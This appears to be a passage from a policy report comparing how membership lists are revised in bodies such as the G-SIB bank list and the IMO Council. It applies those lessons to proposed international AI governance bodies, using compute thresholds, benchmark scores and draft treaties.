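A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's total exposures (roughly, its loans, investments and other commitments) therefore scores 300 for size. The indicators in each group combine into a group score, and the bank's overall score is the average of the five group scores. A bank normally joins the list if its overall score reaches 130. The table shows the calculation for an invented bank.

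| Group, each worth 20 per cent | Indicators | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 178 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 186 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms; securities issued | 130 |
| Difficulty of replacement | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume | 80 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 60 |
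| Average | | 127 |

The size score is based on assumed exposures of €2 trillion, out of a sample total of €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024. The cross-border score is based on an assumed €500 billion of claims and €400 billion of liabilities abroad. The other three scores are themselves assumed. With a score of 127, the bank stays off the list, but an extra €100 billion of foreign claims would raise its score to 131 and put it on.

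The cut-off has stayed at 130 since the end of 2012, but a bank's score also depends on what the other banks do. The sample's total exposures grew from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank that stayed the same size would have lost 41 per cent of its size score. Such a bank can drop off the list without anyone proposing to remove it.

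Supervisors can override the score, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare and wants documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. Each therefore needs more evidence for the outcome it has more reason to want. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision, though they are not entirely neutral because many of them represent countries with banks on the list.

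The rules also allow changes to the score itself, and the version in force in 2026 calls for a review every three years. Better Regulation's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023) indicates that the version taking effect in January 2027 changes this review process.

The 2026 list, published on 25 November, names the same 29 banks as every year since 2023, when China's Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). But the FSB also sorts the banks into five groups with different capital requirements, and banks do move between them. BNP Paribas moved up, so its extra capital requirement rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Japan's MUFG moved down, from 1.5 to 1 per cent. For a bank with €1 trillion of such assets, half a percentage point is €5 billion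 of capital. Three other banks had changed groups a year earlier (FSB, 2025). The FSB keeps the highest group, with a requirement of 3.5 per cent, empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further (Portfolio, 2026, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*).

The list has changed more over a longer period. It also had 29 banks when the FSB first published it in 2011. Commerzbank, Credit Suisse, Dexia, Lloyds, Nordea, Royal Bank of Scotland and UniCredit have since left, and four Chinese banks, two Canadian banks and Standard Chartered have replaced them. The Chinese entries reflect a shift in the world economy. Bank of China was the only Chinese bank on the list in 2011, and by 2025 the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China had become the first Chinese bank to reach the third group, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Banks can also return.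 GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reports the removal of the French group BPCE, which is now back on the list.

Some banks left the list for reasons other than a lower score. Credit Suisse disappeared because UBS took it over, and European governments broke up Dexia after it nearly collapsed in 2011. Banks can also try to lower their scores by reducing some of their business for a few weeks at the end of the year, because the score mostly uses figures from a single date. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

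### Elections to the IMO Council

The Council supervises the IMO's work between meetings of the Assembly, which includes all member states. The IMO divides the Council's 40 seats into three categories, as Maritimafrica's *2026-2027 IMO Council elected* sets out. Category (a) has ten seats for the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services, and category (b) has ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade. The twenty seats in category (c) go to other states with special maritime interests, chosen so that every major region has representatives. (The boards of the nuclear and civil aviation agencies also have seats for states that are prominent in the relevant technology or industry.)

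The rule gives no formula for measuring a state's interest in shipping. Candidates choose a category, and the Assembly elects the Council by secret ballot for a two-year term. Each state has one vote and none has a veto. India received 154 of the 169 valid votes in category (b) in November 2025, the category's highest total, according to Daily Excelsior's *India re-elected to IMO Council for 2026-27 with highest vote tally*.

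In the two categories based on economic weight, the membership has hardly changed. The table shows category (a) after the last three elections.

| Council term | Category (a) |
|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Norway, Panama, Russia, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2024–2025 | The same, with Liberia in place of Russia |
| 2026–2027 | No change |

All ten members of category (b) also kept their seats in the 2025 election, which The Maritime Executive's *IMO Council 2026-2027 Elected Setting Stage for Work on Key Issues* (2025) called "tense, fiercely fought".

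Russia lost more because of its invasion of Ukraine than because of its ships. When Russia failed to return to the Council in 2025, the British government said it had successfully campaigned to keep Russia off, according to MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025). Still, the 2023 change made category (a) fit its criterion better, because Liberia has one of the largest registered fleets in the world. Britain and the United States have much smaller registered fleets but keep their seats. That is defensible if "shipping services" includes insurance, finance and ships that owners register abroad, and the rule lets the voters decide whether it does.

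Voters do not always have such freedom. The IMO's original convention required the Assembly to include at least eight of "the largest ship-owning nations" in its safety committee. In 1959, the Assembly left out Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. Several established maritime countries argued that foreigners owned most of those ships. In 1960, the International Court of Justice advised that the wording referred to registered tonnage, so the committee's membership was invalid. The Assembly then elected a new committee that included both countries. The measurable criterion gave the excluded states grounds for a legal challenge, which a general reference to "interest" would hardly have done.

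Member states adopted an amendment in 2021 that would enlarge the Council to 52 seats and extend terms from two years to four. Too few states had ratified it for it to apply to the 2025 election. The amendment would make room for more states, but voters could replace them only half as often.

### Which lists change most?

| Rule | Automatic or political? | Interval | Entries | Exits | Founders' privileges |
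|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic vote | Political; existing voters must all agree | None; on application | 17 of today's 29 voters | None for lack of research | Twelve founders need not pass the test |
| IMF voting shares | Political, with a formula as a guide; needs 85% of votes | At most 5 years | No new seats; 6% of quotas moved in 2016 | No seats lost | None by name, but the United States has a veto |
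| Bank list | Mostly automatic; supervisors can adjust the result | 1 year | None in 2026; seven of today's banks were not on the 2011 list | None in 2026; seven of the 2011 banks have gone | None |
| IMO Council, category (a) | Political; all member states vote | 2 years | Liberia, in 2023 | Russia, in 2023 | None |

Lists may change most when a formula determines membership, when being listed is a burden rather than a prize, and when sitting members have no veto. The bank list comes close to meeting all three conditions, and about a quarter of its members have changed in fifteen years. At the IMF, where one member can block a change in shares, only one major realignment has taken effect in that time. Every Antarctic voting member can block changes, and none has lost its vote for inactivity.

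Other facts fit less well. The number of Antarctic voters has more than doubled, even though a vote there is valuable, no formula decides who gets one, and every voter has a veto. The founders benefited from admitting newcomers, who brought research stations and made the treaty look less like a private club. A veto therefore does not always stop new members from joining, but it makes removing existing ones very unlikely. The IMO also removed a sitting member from a valuable seat without using a formula. That change, one seat in ten over two elections, is not slow compared with a quarter of the bank list in fifteen years, though a single case is not enough to establish a rate.

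Four cases are too few to tell whether a list changes because a formula decides it, because a place on it is a burden rather than a benefit, or because no one can veto the change. Only the bank list uses a formula, and it is also the only one on which a place is mainly a burden, so either could explain why it changes. A burden alone is probably not enough, since rising economies have stayed off the climate annexes by using a right to refuse, which banks lack. In the IMO and the Antarctic Treaty, a place is a benefit and no formula decides who gets it. The two differ over the veto, but they also differ in other ways. For example, IMO seats are limited in number and expire, so some candidates have to lose.

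The amount of change is also a poor measure of success, because a list can stay the same when the facts have not changed. The bank list's stability since 2023 may be an example. The IMF's shares are more clearly out of date, since China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has little more than 6 per cent of the quotas. A proper test would compare how much the facts changed with how much each list changed, across many more bodies. For now, there is moderate evidence for the case against vetoes, mainly from exits. The evidence for a formula is weaker, and these bodies provide very little evidence about the separate effect of making membership a burden.

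### Conditions for a working revision rule

The default when nobody acts seems to matter as much as the hypothesis's three conditions. An Antarctic Treaty party with a vote keeps it, and an IMF member keeps its share, unless the others agree on a change. An IMO seat ends after two years, so the member has to win it again. The FSB calculates new scores every year, so a bank that has become less important does not stay on the list just because regulators cannot agree to remove it. An AI body could likewise have seats that expire unless the member qualifies again, so that a declining member could not keep its seat by delaying a decision.

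A regular review also needs evidence that the reviewers can check. Banking supervisors can demand data from the banks, and the Basel Committee publishes enough of it for outsiders to follow the calculation. The Antarctic test has no agreed measure, so even an annual review might turn into a dispute about what "substantial" means.

The bank list is a better model for assigning duties than for giving out votes. If an AI body used a score to decide which developers must report dangerous incidents, developers would have reason to keep their scores down, but outside regulators could resist those efforts, as they do with banks. If the same score gave governments votes, governments would want high scores and would help decide how to calculate them. Membership that combined duties with votes would be closer to an IMF quota, which governments seek despite its costs.

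The bank list's timetable would be too slow for AI. The 2026 list mostly uses data from the end of 2025, and any increase in a bank's capital requirement takes effect in January 2028. That delay is reasonable for large banks, which need time to raise capital and seldom change much in two years. But AI developers' positions can change within months, so a two-year delay could give a seat to a developer that had already fallen behind.

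## Which measure could decide membership, and whom would it admit over time?

Banking supervisors can demand the figures they need to score a bank, but an AI body would first have to agree on what to measure. It could use the compute that went into a model, the model's test scores, how far the model lags behind the leader, or the computing power on a state's territory. These measures would produce different lists of members, and a government could try to inflate any measure to gain votes or understate it to avoid duties.

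### Training compute

Training compute measures the resources that went into a model. The developer knows the figure from its own records, and an inspector with access to the data centre's logs could check it. Outsiders have to estimate it, as Epoch AI does from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If the developer has published none of this, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark results. For the most secretive developers, a compute test based on outside estimates would therefore in effect be a test of benchmark scores.

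A developer that wanted to stay under a compute threshold could leave some of its computing out of the total, such as what it used to generate training data. One that wanted to exceed the threshold could waste compute, since a badly designed training run counts as much as a good one. A rich government without a strong developer could more or less buy membership this way.

Lawmakers have chosen compute anyway, because it gives them a single number to write into a law. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares the main laws. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and gives developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" extra duties on cybersecurity and reporting. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The EU authorities can change their threshold, and they can also designate a model below it, case by case,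 based on its capabilities. The two state laws don't explicitly provide for such designations. All three laws use the threshold to place duties on developers, not to give anyone a vote.

### How many models pass a fixed line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass these lines by the end of 2028. They published the forecast in April 2025 and built it in four steps:

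1. They projected the world's total computing for AI, with a median growth of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend in training compute (6.3-fold).
2. They assumed that 40 per cent of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that.
3. They assumed that the largest training run of each year would take between 5 and 50 per cent of the training total.
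4. They divided the rest among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when models in a size class ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total.

They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results and, in brackets, the range that covers 90 per cent of the runs.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
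|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The columns differ partly because the first two are running totals, which can never fall, while the last counts only new models. But the difference remains if all three count new models. On the median figures, about 22 new models pass 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, while the number near the largest run hardly changes.

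The reason lies in the fourth step. If a size class ten times larger gets ten times as much compute, each class contains about the same number of models, and in this forecast that number is roughly 15 a year. With a largest run of M and a line at L, this gives

new models above the line ≈ 15 × log₁₀(M/L)

When the largest run is 100 times the threshold, about 30 new models exceed the threshold each year. At 1,000 times, about 45 do. A frontier-relative threshold rises in proportion to the largest run, so the number of new models that exceed it each year stays the same.

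The steady 14 to 16 models a year therefore follow largely from the assumption that the distribution of sizes keeps its shape. The historical counts vary more. In Kumar and Manning's data, 7 models were within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. The list also stays short only while the leading developers keep training bigger models. Kumar and Manning's model gives 31 for 2024, about twice its usual figure, because the largest run recorded that year was no bigger than 2023's.

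The forecast has held up so far, but the available checks are weak. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted 33, apparently in mid-2025, which is about halfway between the two. For 10^26, a separate Epoch AI projection of around 30 models by the start of 2027 falls within Kumar and Manning's range. But both projections extrapolate from Epoch AI's data, so they would tend to agree even if they were wrong.

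A full count for late 2026 would be a better test, but it is getting harder to make. Epoch AI's table of tested models lists Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 as above 10^26 FLOP, but it has no compute figures for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Kumar and Manning also warn that their source covers only notable models, so their medians are probably too low.

These are counts of models, but the members of a body would be states or perhaps companies. Twelve of the models that Epoch AI's table puts above 10^25 come from six developers in three countries (the United States, China and France). A list of 165 models could still qualify only a small number of governments for membership.

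The EU's power to move its threshold would matter much more if the threshold decided which governments held seats. On the median forecast for the end of 2026, raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove 53 of the 77 models. That is a sensible way for a regulator to concentrate on the most powerful systems, but in a membership body it could unseat a government whose developers had not declined.

### Why compute is losing its hold

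Compute has always been an imperfect guide to capability, and it has become a worse one. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 1/86 of the compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

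A line at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would also have admitted some developers ahead of more capable ones. In January 2025, France's Mistral Large 2 was above the line and DeepSeek-R1 was well below it, although R1 scored 11 points higher on the index. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just under the line.

Better methods explain much of this, since they cut the compute needed for a given capability roughly sixfold a year. Distillation adds to the problem because a student model benefits from the compute that went into its teacher, but its compute total includes only its own training.

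Developers and users can also improve a system after training has finished. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of improvement that do not come from a better model:

- **Inference gain** comes from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. With one such technique, a Qwen model of only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
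- **Systems gain** comes from the software around the model, such as tools, detailed instructions or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of this kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on software flaws or pathogens.

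None of these appears in a figure for training compute. Systems gains also spread easily, because anyone who learns how to build the software can copy it. Asset gains can be hard for a membership body to detect, because a government with no leading developer could combine an open-weight model with its own secret data and get a more dangerous system than any public test would reveal.

Most of the paper's authors work for Google DeepMind, and a model developer has some interest in directing regulators' attention beyond models. But they accept that rules for models will remain important, and the examples are hard to dismiss. Compute still helps regulators find the few developers who can attempt the largest training runs, though it is a poor way to find everyone who can match last year's best model.

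### Test scores

Scores come closer to what a body cares about because they measure what a system can do, but they depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with.

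Both results are legitimate. The foundation treats the first result as the fair comparison between developers, since everyone gets the same software. The second is arguably better evidence of what OpenAI can do with its own model. If a seat required 80 per cent, whether OpenAI qualified would depend on the set-up.

Combining many tests into one index reduces this problem but does not remove it. In one edition of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In a later edition, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 0.3. Both differences are well within the margins of error, so neither edition is wrong. But a rule that gave a seat only to the developer with the highest score would have moved the seat from Google to OpenAI.

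Percentage gaps can be even more misleading. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. According to Fortune (2026), Stanford measured the gap in Arena scores, which come from people comparing two models' answers. These scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points and the follower 1,460, a gap of 2.7 per cent. People should then prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent. A rule that admitted anyone within 2 per cent of the leader would therefore exclude or admit the follower depending on where the scale starts.

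Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI could run the tests, though both belong to likely members, and a rival would want its own evaluators present. Evaluators can limit exaggeration by using private tests and running the weights themselves. Under-reporting is much harder to catch, because they would have to show that a model could have done better than it did. A developer that wants to avoid duties can submit an older model or train a version to do badly on the tested tasks.

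### Lag behind the leader

A lag measures how long a leader's advantage lasts, which matters for any plan to prepare defences before a capability spreads. Anyone with a reliable record of scores and release dates can calculate it. But every weakness in the scores also affects the lag, and estimates of the lag for one model can differ by six months.

Developers can also distort the dates. A follower could rush out a model just before a review. A leader that wanted to keep others out could publish verified results for a model it had not yet released, which would make the date of each achievement earlier and lengthen everyone else's lag. If it wanted a rival to share its duties, it could keep those results secret.

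A body could avoid some of this by setting the limit in points instead of months. The limit would be easier to apply, but the number of months it represents would change over time. Epoch AI finds that the leaders have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length, while models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. A gap of 15 points is about 13 months at the faster pace and two and a half years at the slower one.

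### Computing power on a state's territory

A body could count the chips in each country instead of looking at models. This measures what a state could train or run in future. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Inspectors could check this more easily than a test score. A data centre of that size is a large building that draws more than 100 megawatts, and chip manufacturers keep sales records. A government could still inflate its total with obsolete or idle chips, or hide capacity by spreading it across many small sites. Inspectors would also learn little from a chip count about how owners use their chips. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 per cent or more of AI computing goes to experiments and to running finished models.

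The bigger difficulty is that chips on a state's territory may serve someone else. A small country with cheap electricity could qualify because an American company had built a data centre there, even if no local developer had trained a large model. A Chinese company that rented chips abroad would add to the host country's total, not China's. The United States introduced its November licensing rule because Chinese companies use data centres outside China.

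That is a serious flaw if the aim is to find the governments with authority over leading developers. It matters less for an agreement that limits training, because inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter the building. The host therefore belongs in such an agreement even if it has never built a model.

### Who would have qualified, 2023 to 2026

Whether the threshold is absolute or relative to the frontier affects the list at least as much as the choice of measure. The next table applies both kinds of threshold to Epoch AI's index, using the country Epoch AI gives for each developer. The absolute threshold is 126, the score of the original GPT-4. The relative threshold is 15 points below the leading score, or about a year's progress at the recent pace. The newest scores are from May 2026, so the last column is partly an estimate.

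| | March 2023 | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 126 (GPT-4) | 143 (o1) | at least 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Fixed line at 126 | United States | United States, China, France | United States, China, France and probably many others |
| Line 15 points below the leader | United States | United States, China, France | United States, China |

Only three countries have a tested model above the fixed line, but the actual number could be higher. The table gives no score for several models from Canada's Cohere, so they could be above or below the line. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon-180B, from September 2023, was tested and scored 111.

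The stronger reason to expect many more names on the list is that matching a given capability takes less compute each year. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, beat GPT-4's score with about a twenty-third of its compute, almost exactly the reduction expected if the compute required fell sixfold each year. If that rate continued to the end of 2026, matching GPT-4 would take about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A hundred chips could do that in little more than a week, so a good university could qualify its country for membership. If the rule also counted adapted versions of other developers' models, a few engineers could qualify their country by adapting a downloaded copy of Qwen.

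If a danger begins at GPT-4's level, such a long list would be accurate, but it would no longer help anyone choose a small group.

The moving line keeps the list short by removing members that fall behind. In January 2025, Mistral Large 2 put France 14 points behind the leader, just inside the line. By May 2026, a developer needed at least 144 points. Mistral Medium 3, released a year earlier, had scored 135. Unless a newer model, such as Mistral Large 3, reached 144, France would lose its seat even though its developers had not got worse. China would keep its seat comfortably, since Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind the leader in May and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on Raschka's index in December.

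France's membership depends heavily on where the limit is set. With a limit of 10 points instead of 15, France would still have qualified in July 2024, when Mistral Large 2 came out less than 3 points behind the leader, but it would have lost its seat by January 2025. It could have kept its seat longer under a looser, human judgement. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 includes Mistral Large 3, alongside five American models and DeepSeek V4, but the memo gives no minimum score.

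Britain's membership depends on which country Google DeepMind counts toward, and a capability test can't settle that. Epoch AI's newer table treats the company, which is based in London but American-owned, as American. An earlier Epoch AI table lists it under both countries. If the body followed the earlier practice, Britain would have qualified under both lines in January 2025 and would still qualify in 2026, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 3 points of the leader. A membership rule would need to say whether a state qualifies through a company's ownership, its headquarters or the location of its researchers. The American order to suspend Fable 5 suggests another criterion, whether the government can make the company obey.

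A body could also admit members by rank. For its own research, Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they come out. A rule like that fixes the number of places, but all five could go to companies from one country, and the sixth developer could be almost as good as the fifth.

### Separate lines for entry and exit

A moving line can remove members that have fallen behind, but it can also remove and readmit the same state repeatedly. Suppose a state has lags of 5, 7, 5 and 8 months at four successive reviews. Under a single six-month limit, its status changes at every review after the first. The alternative is to admit a state only if its lag is six months or less, and to remove it only if its lag exceeds twelve.

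| Review | Lag | One line at six months | Enter at six, leave above twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 months | Enters | Enters |
| Second | 7 months | Leaves | Stays |
| Third | 5 months | Returns | Stays |
| Fourth | 8 months | Leaves | Stays |

A thermostat works the same way. It switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute.

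The gap between the lines should be wide enough to absorb measurement error. Suppose a state stays exactly six months behind, but each review's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two months. With a single line at six months, each review would be equally likely to place the state on either side. With a second line at twelve months, a review would remove the state only if it overestimated the lag by more than six months, which happens about once in 740 reviews.

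However, separate lines for entry and exit can also keep a wrongly admitted state on the list. A state that is really nine months behind would have about a 1 in 15 chance of passing the entry test by luck at any review. Once in, it would have the same chance at each review of being found more than twelve months behind, so it would stay for 15 reviews on average. Requiring two passes in a row would cut the chance of such an entry to about 1 in 220, but a state that has really caught up would have to wait for another review. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is probably unrealistic, because an evaluator that is too generous to a developer one year may well be too generous the next.

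China's record shows roughly how the two rules would work. Since 2023, its models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A single six-month limit would have excluded China for part of that time, possibly more than once. With separate entry and exit limits, China would have joined when its lag first fell to six months and stayed until it rose above twelve. It would have joined once and remained a member if the longest lag came before it qualified. That is probably what happened, since DeepSeek-V2, one of the first Chinese models to come close to GPT-4's score, appeared almost 14 months after GPT-4's release.

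Separate lines favour existing members. A member that slips to ten months behind keeps its vote, while a state that has improved from fifteen months behind to ten has none, even though their developers are now equally good. The upper line limits this advantage, because a member that keeps falling behind will eventually cross it. Moving the lines closer would treat the two states more equally, but would also bring back some of the repeated exits.

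## What revisable membership rules have been proposed for AI, and would they work?

Separate thresholds for entry and exit are useful only if a treaty obliges someone to apply them. Most proposals for AI bodies omit this duty. They describe the first members in some detail, and several allow for new members, but few specify when someone must review the list or how a member would leave.

### Two founders who may invite others

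The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposed by four researchers at MIRI. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The researchers hope nearly every state will join.

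An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members, the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates the monitoring. It could invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

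Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow. They mention states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" as possible members, and leave the choice to negotiation. The draft contains no test for new members and no date for considering them, and both founders would have to agree to each addition.

The draft also has no way to remove a Council member, even one that breaks the agreement. The penalties for a breach include extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Since the Council acts by consensus, a founder could presumably block a finding against itself, and could certainly block a surprise inspection on its own territory.

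A third member would get a vote but still not the same powers as the founders, unless the Council also amended the clauses that name the United States and China. Those clauses would require written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site for each training run that needs approval, and would require the technical body to pass everything it learned to those two governments.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related draft treaty with a different amendment rule. Under Article XIV, any party may propose a change, a third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it. If that treaty's council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. If the treaty text contained the membership list, one state that benefited from an outdated list could therefore block its revision. In the agreement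 by Scher and colleagues, the Council alone can amend the text, and other parties can only make recommendations. This is much faster, but the excluded states cannot force a change.

### Seats for states and companies above a compute line

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes automatic entry. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a body under the G20 that would agree on standards for national regulators to adopt, without a binding treaty. G20 members would join from the start, along with any other state where a company above a certain compute threshold has its headquarters. A state that qualified later would also become a full member. The companies would vote too.

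The threshold would affect votes as well as membership. A state's votes would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one, and the states together would have twice as many votes as the companies. SCSP leaves some details open, so this example relies on one reading of the proposal. Suppose twenty states belong, and the qualifying companies are seven American, four Chinese, one French and one from the United Arab Emirates. The states then have 7 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 29 votes, and the thirteen companies share 14.5. If each company votes with its government, the American side has 34 per cent of all votes and the Chinese side 19 per cent, so together they have a majority.

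The proposal has no exit rule. SCSP cites the United Arab Emirates as a state that should qualify, because it released a 40-billion-parameter model in 2023. The Emirates would apparently remain a full member even if it never trained another large model. SCSP also gives no figure for the threshold and no schedule for moving it, so the list could grow every year as training gets cheaper.

### Tests of rules and institutions

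Another group of proposals would base membership on how well a state regulates AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states whose laws and regulators meet international standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. A state without any AI industry could be certified, and the organisation could inspect companies for governments too poor to do so themselves.

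However, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving places on the organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, "whomever they may be at the time", and letting representation change as other states advance. Their model is the IAEA, whose outgoing board chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Their proposal comes closest to revisable membership by capability, but they don't specify a measure of AI capability or how often the board would apply it. They add that the arrangement must preserve a voice for states that are not at the frontier.

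In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining an inspection agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Only states whose rules met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips in large quantities. If a state failed but later complied, the participants could reassess it. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

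Under this plan, practical power would lie with the countries that control the chip supply (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), some of which have no leading AI developer. Every state would formally face the same standards, but the other four seem unlikely to withhold chips from the United States, where Nvidia and most of its largest customers are based.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes three levels of membership for a network of government testing bodies that began with ten members. Countries with an established institute would be core members with votes. Those with newer efforts would be associates, who would join working groups and see some of the shared material. Other governments, companies and universities could be observers. Core members with the most developed institutes,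 probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places in the secretariat, while others would rotate. Making these places permanent conflicts with awarding them to the most developed institutes, because another country could later build a better one.

| Proposal | Who gets a vote or benefit | Who admits newcomers | Scheduled review | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Council | United States and China at first | The sitting members, by consensus | General conference every three years | Withdrawal from the agreement; no removal |
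| SCSP | G20, other host states and companies above a compute line | Automatic | None | None |
| Trager and colleagues, certification | States that regulate to the standard | The organisation | No fixed interval | Loss of certification |
| Trager and colleagues, reserved board places | The most advanced AI states at the time | Left open | No fixed interval | Other states overtake the member |
| Belfield | States that meet safeguards | Participating states, on the agency's findings | No fixed interval | Loss of chip imports until the state complies |
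| Adan and colleagues | Countries with a safety institute | Core members | None for the levels | No procedure |

None of these proposals appears to contain a full timetable and test for revising a list of capability holders.

### Permission to expand and a duty to review

A clause saying that a council "can be expanded" permits its members to expand it but doesn't require them even to discuss doing so. Scher and colleagues propose a mandatory conference every three years, open to all parties, to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, but the conference cannot add or remove Council members. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held similar conferences for half a century without changing the treaty's 1967 cutoff date.

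A duty to review membership would need a date or event that starts the review, a membership test, and someone to apply the test whom the sitting members cannot overrule. It would also need a default, like the expiry of an IMO seat, that takes effect if the members fail to agree.

Scher and colleagues already use such defaults for other purposes. The head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The head's term would end after four years, with one possible renewal, and only the Council seats would have no end date.

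### Rewriting the two-founder draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a good test case for revision rules, because its monitoring would produce the necessary data. Each party would have to register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update the register at least every 90 days. The largest recent training run would be a poor criterion for membership, since the agreement would ban large runs. Computing power on a state's territory would be a better one, because inspectors need the host government's consent whoever owns the chips.

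Under one possible rule, the Council would have to admit any party with at least 10 per cent of all registered computing power in two consecutive registers. Each seat would last a year, and the technical body would renew it if the member had at least 5 per cent in any register that year. The percentages are only examples.

| Design choice | Existing draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | The sitting members decide | Each new register, plus an annual renewal |
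| Entry | By invitation of both founders | Automatic at 10 per cent, if the state has complied |
| Exit | None | The seat expires after a year below 5 per cent |
| Observers | Parties that the Council selects | Every party with a registered cluster, and former members |
| Founders | Named, with no test | Named at first, then the same test as everyone else |
| Powers of inspection | United States and China by name | All current Council members |

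A state that passed 10 per cent on day 130 would appear in the registers of day 210 and day 300, and would get its seat on day 300. Under the existing draft, it could raise the matter at the first conference, around day 1,095, and the founders could still refuse. The delay matters because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest developer would catch up in "a couple of years", which could be before the first conference.

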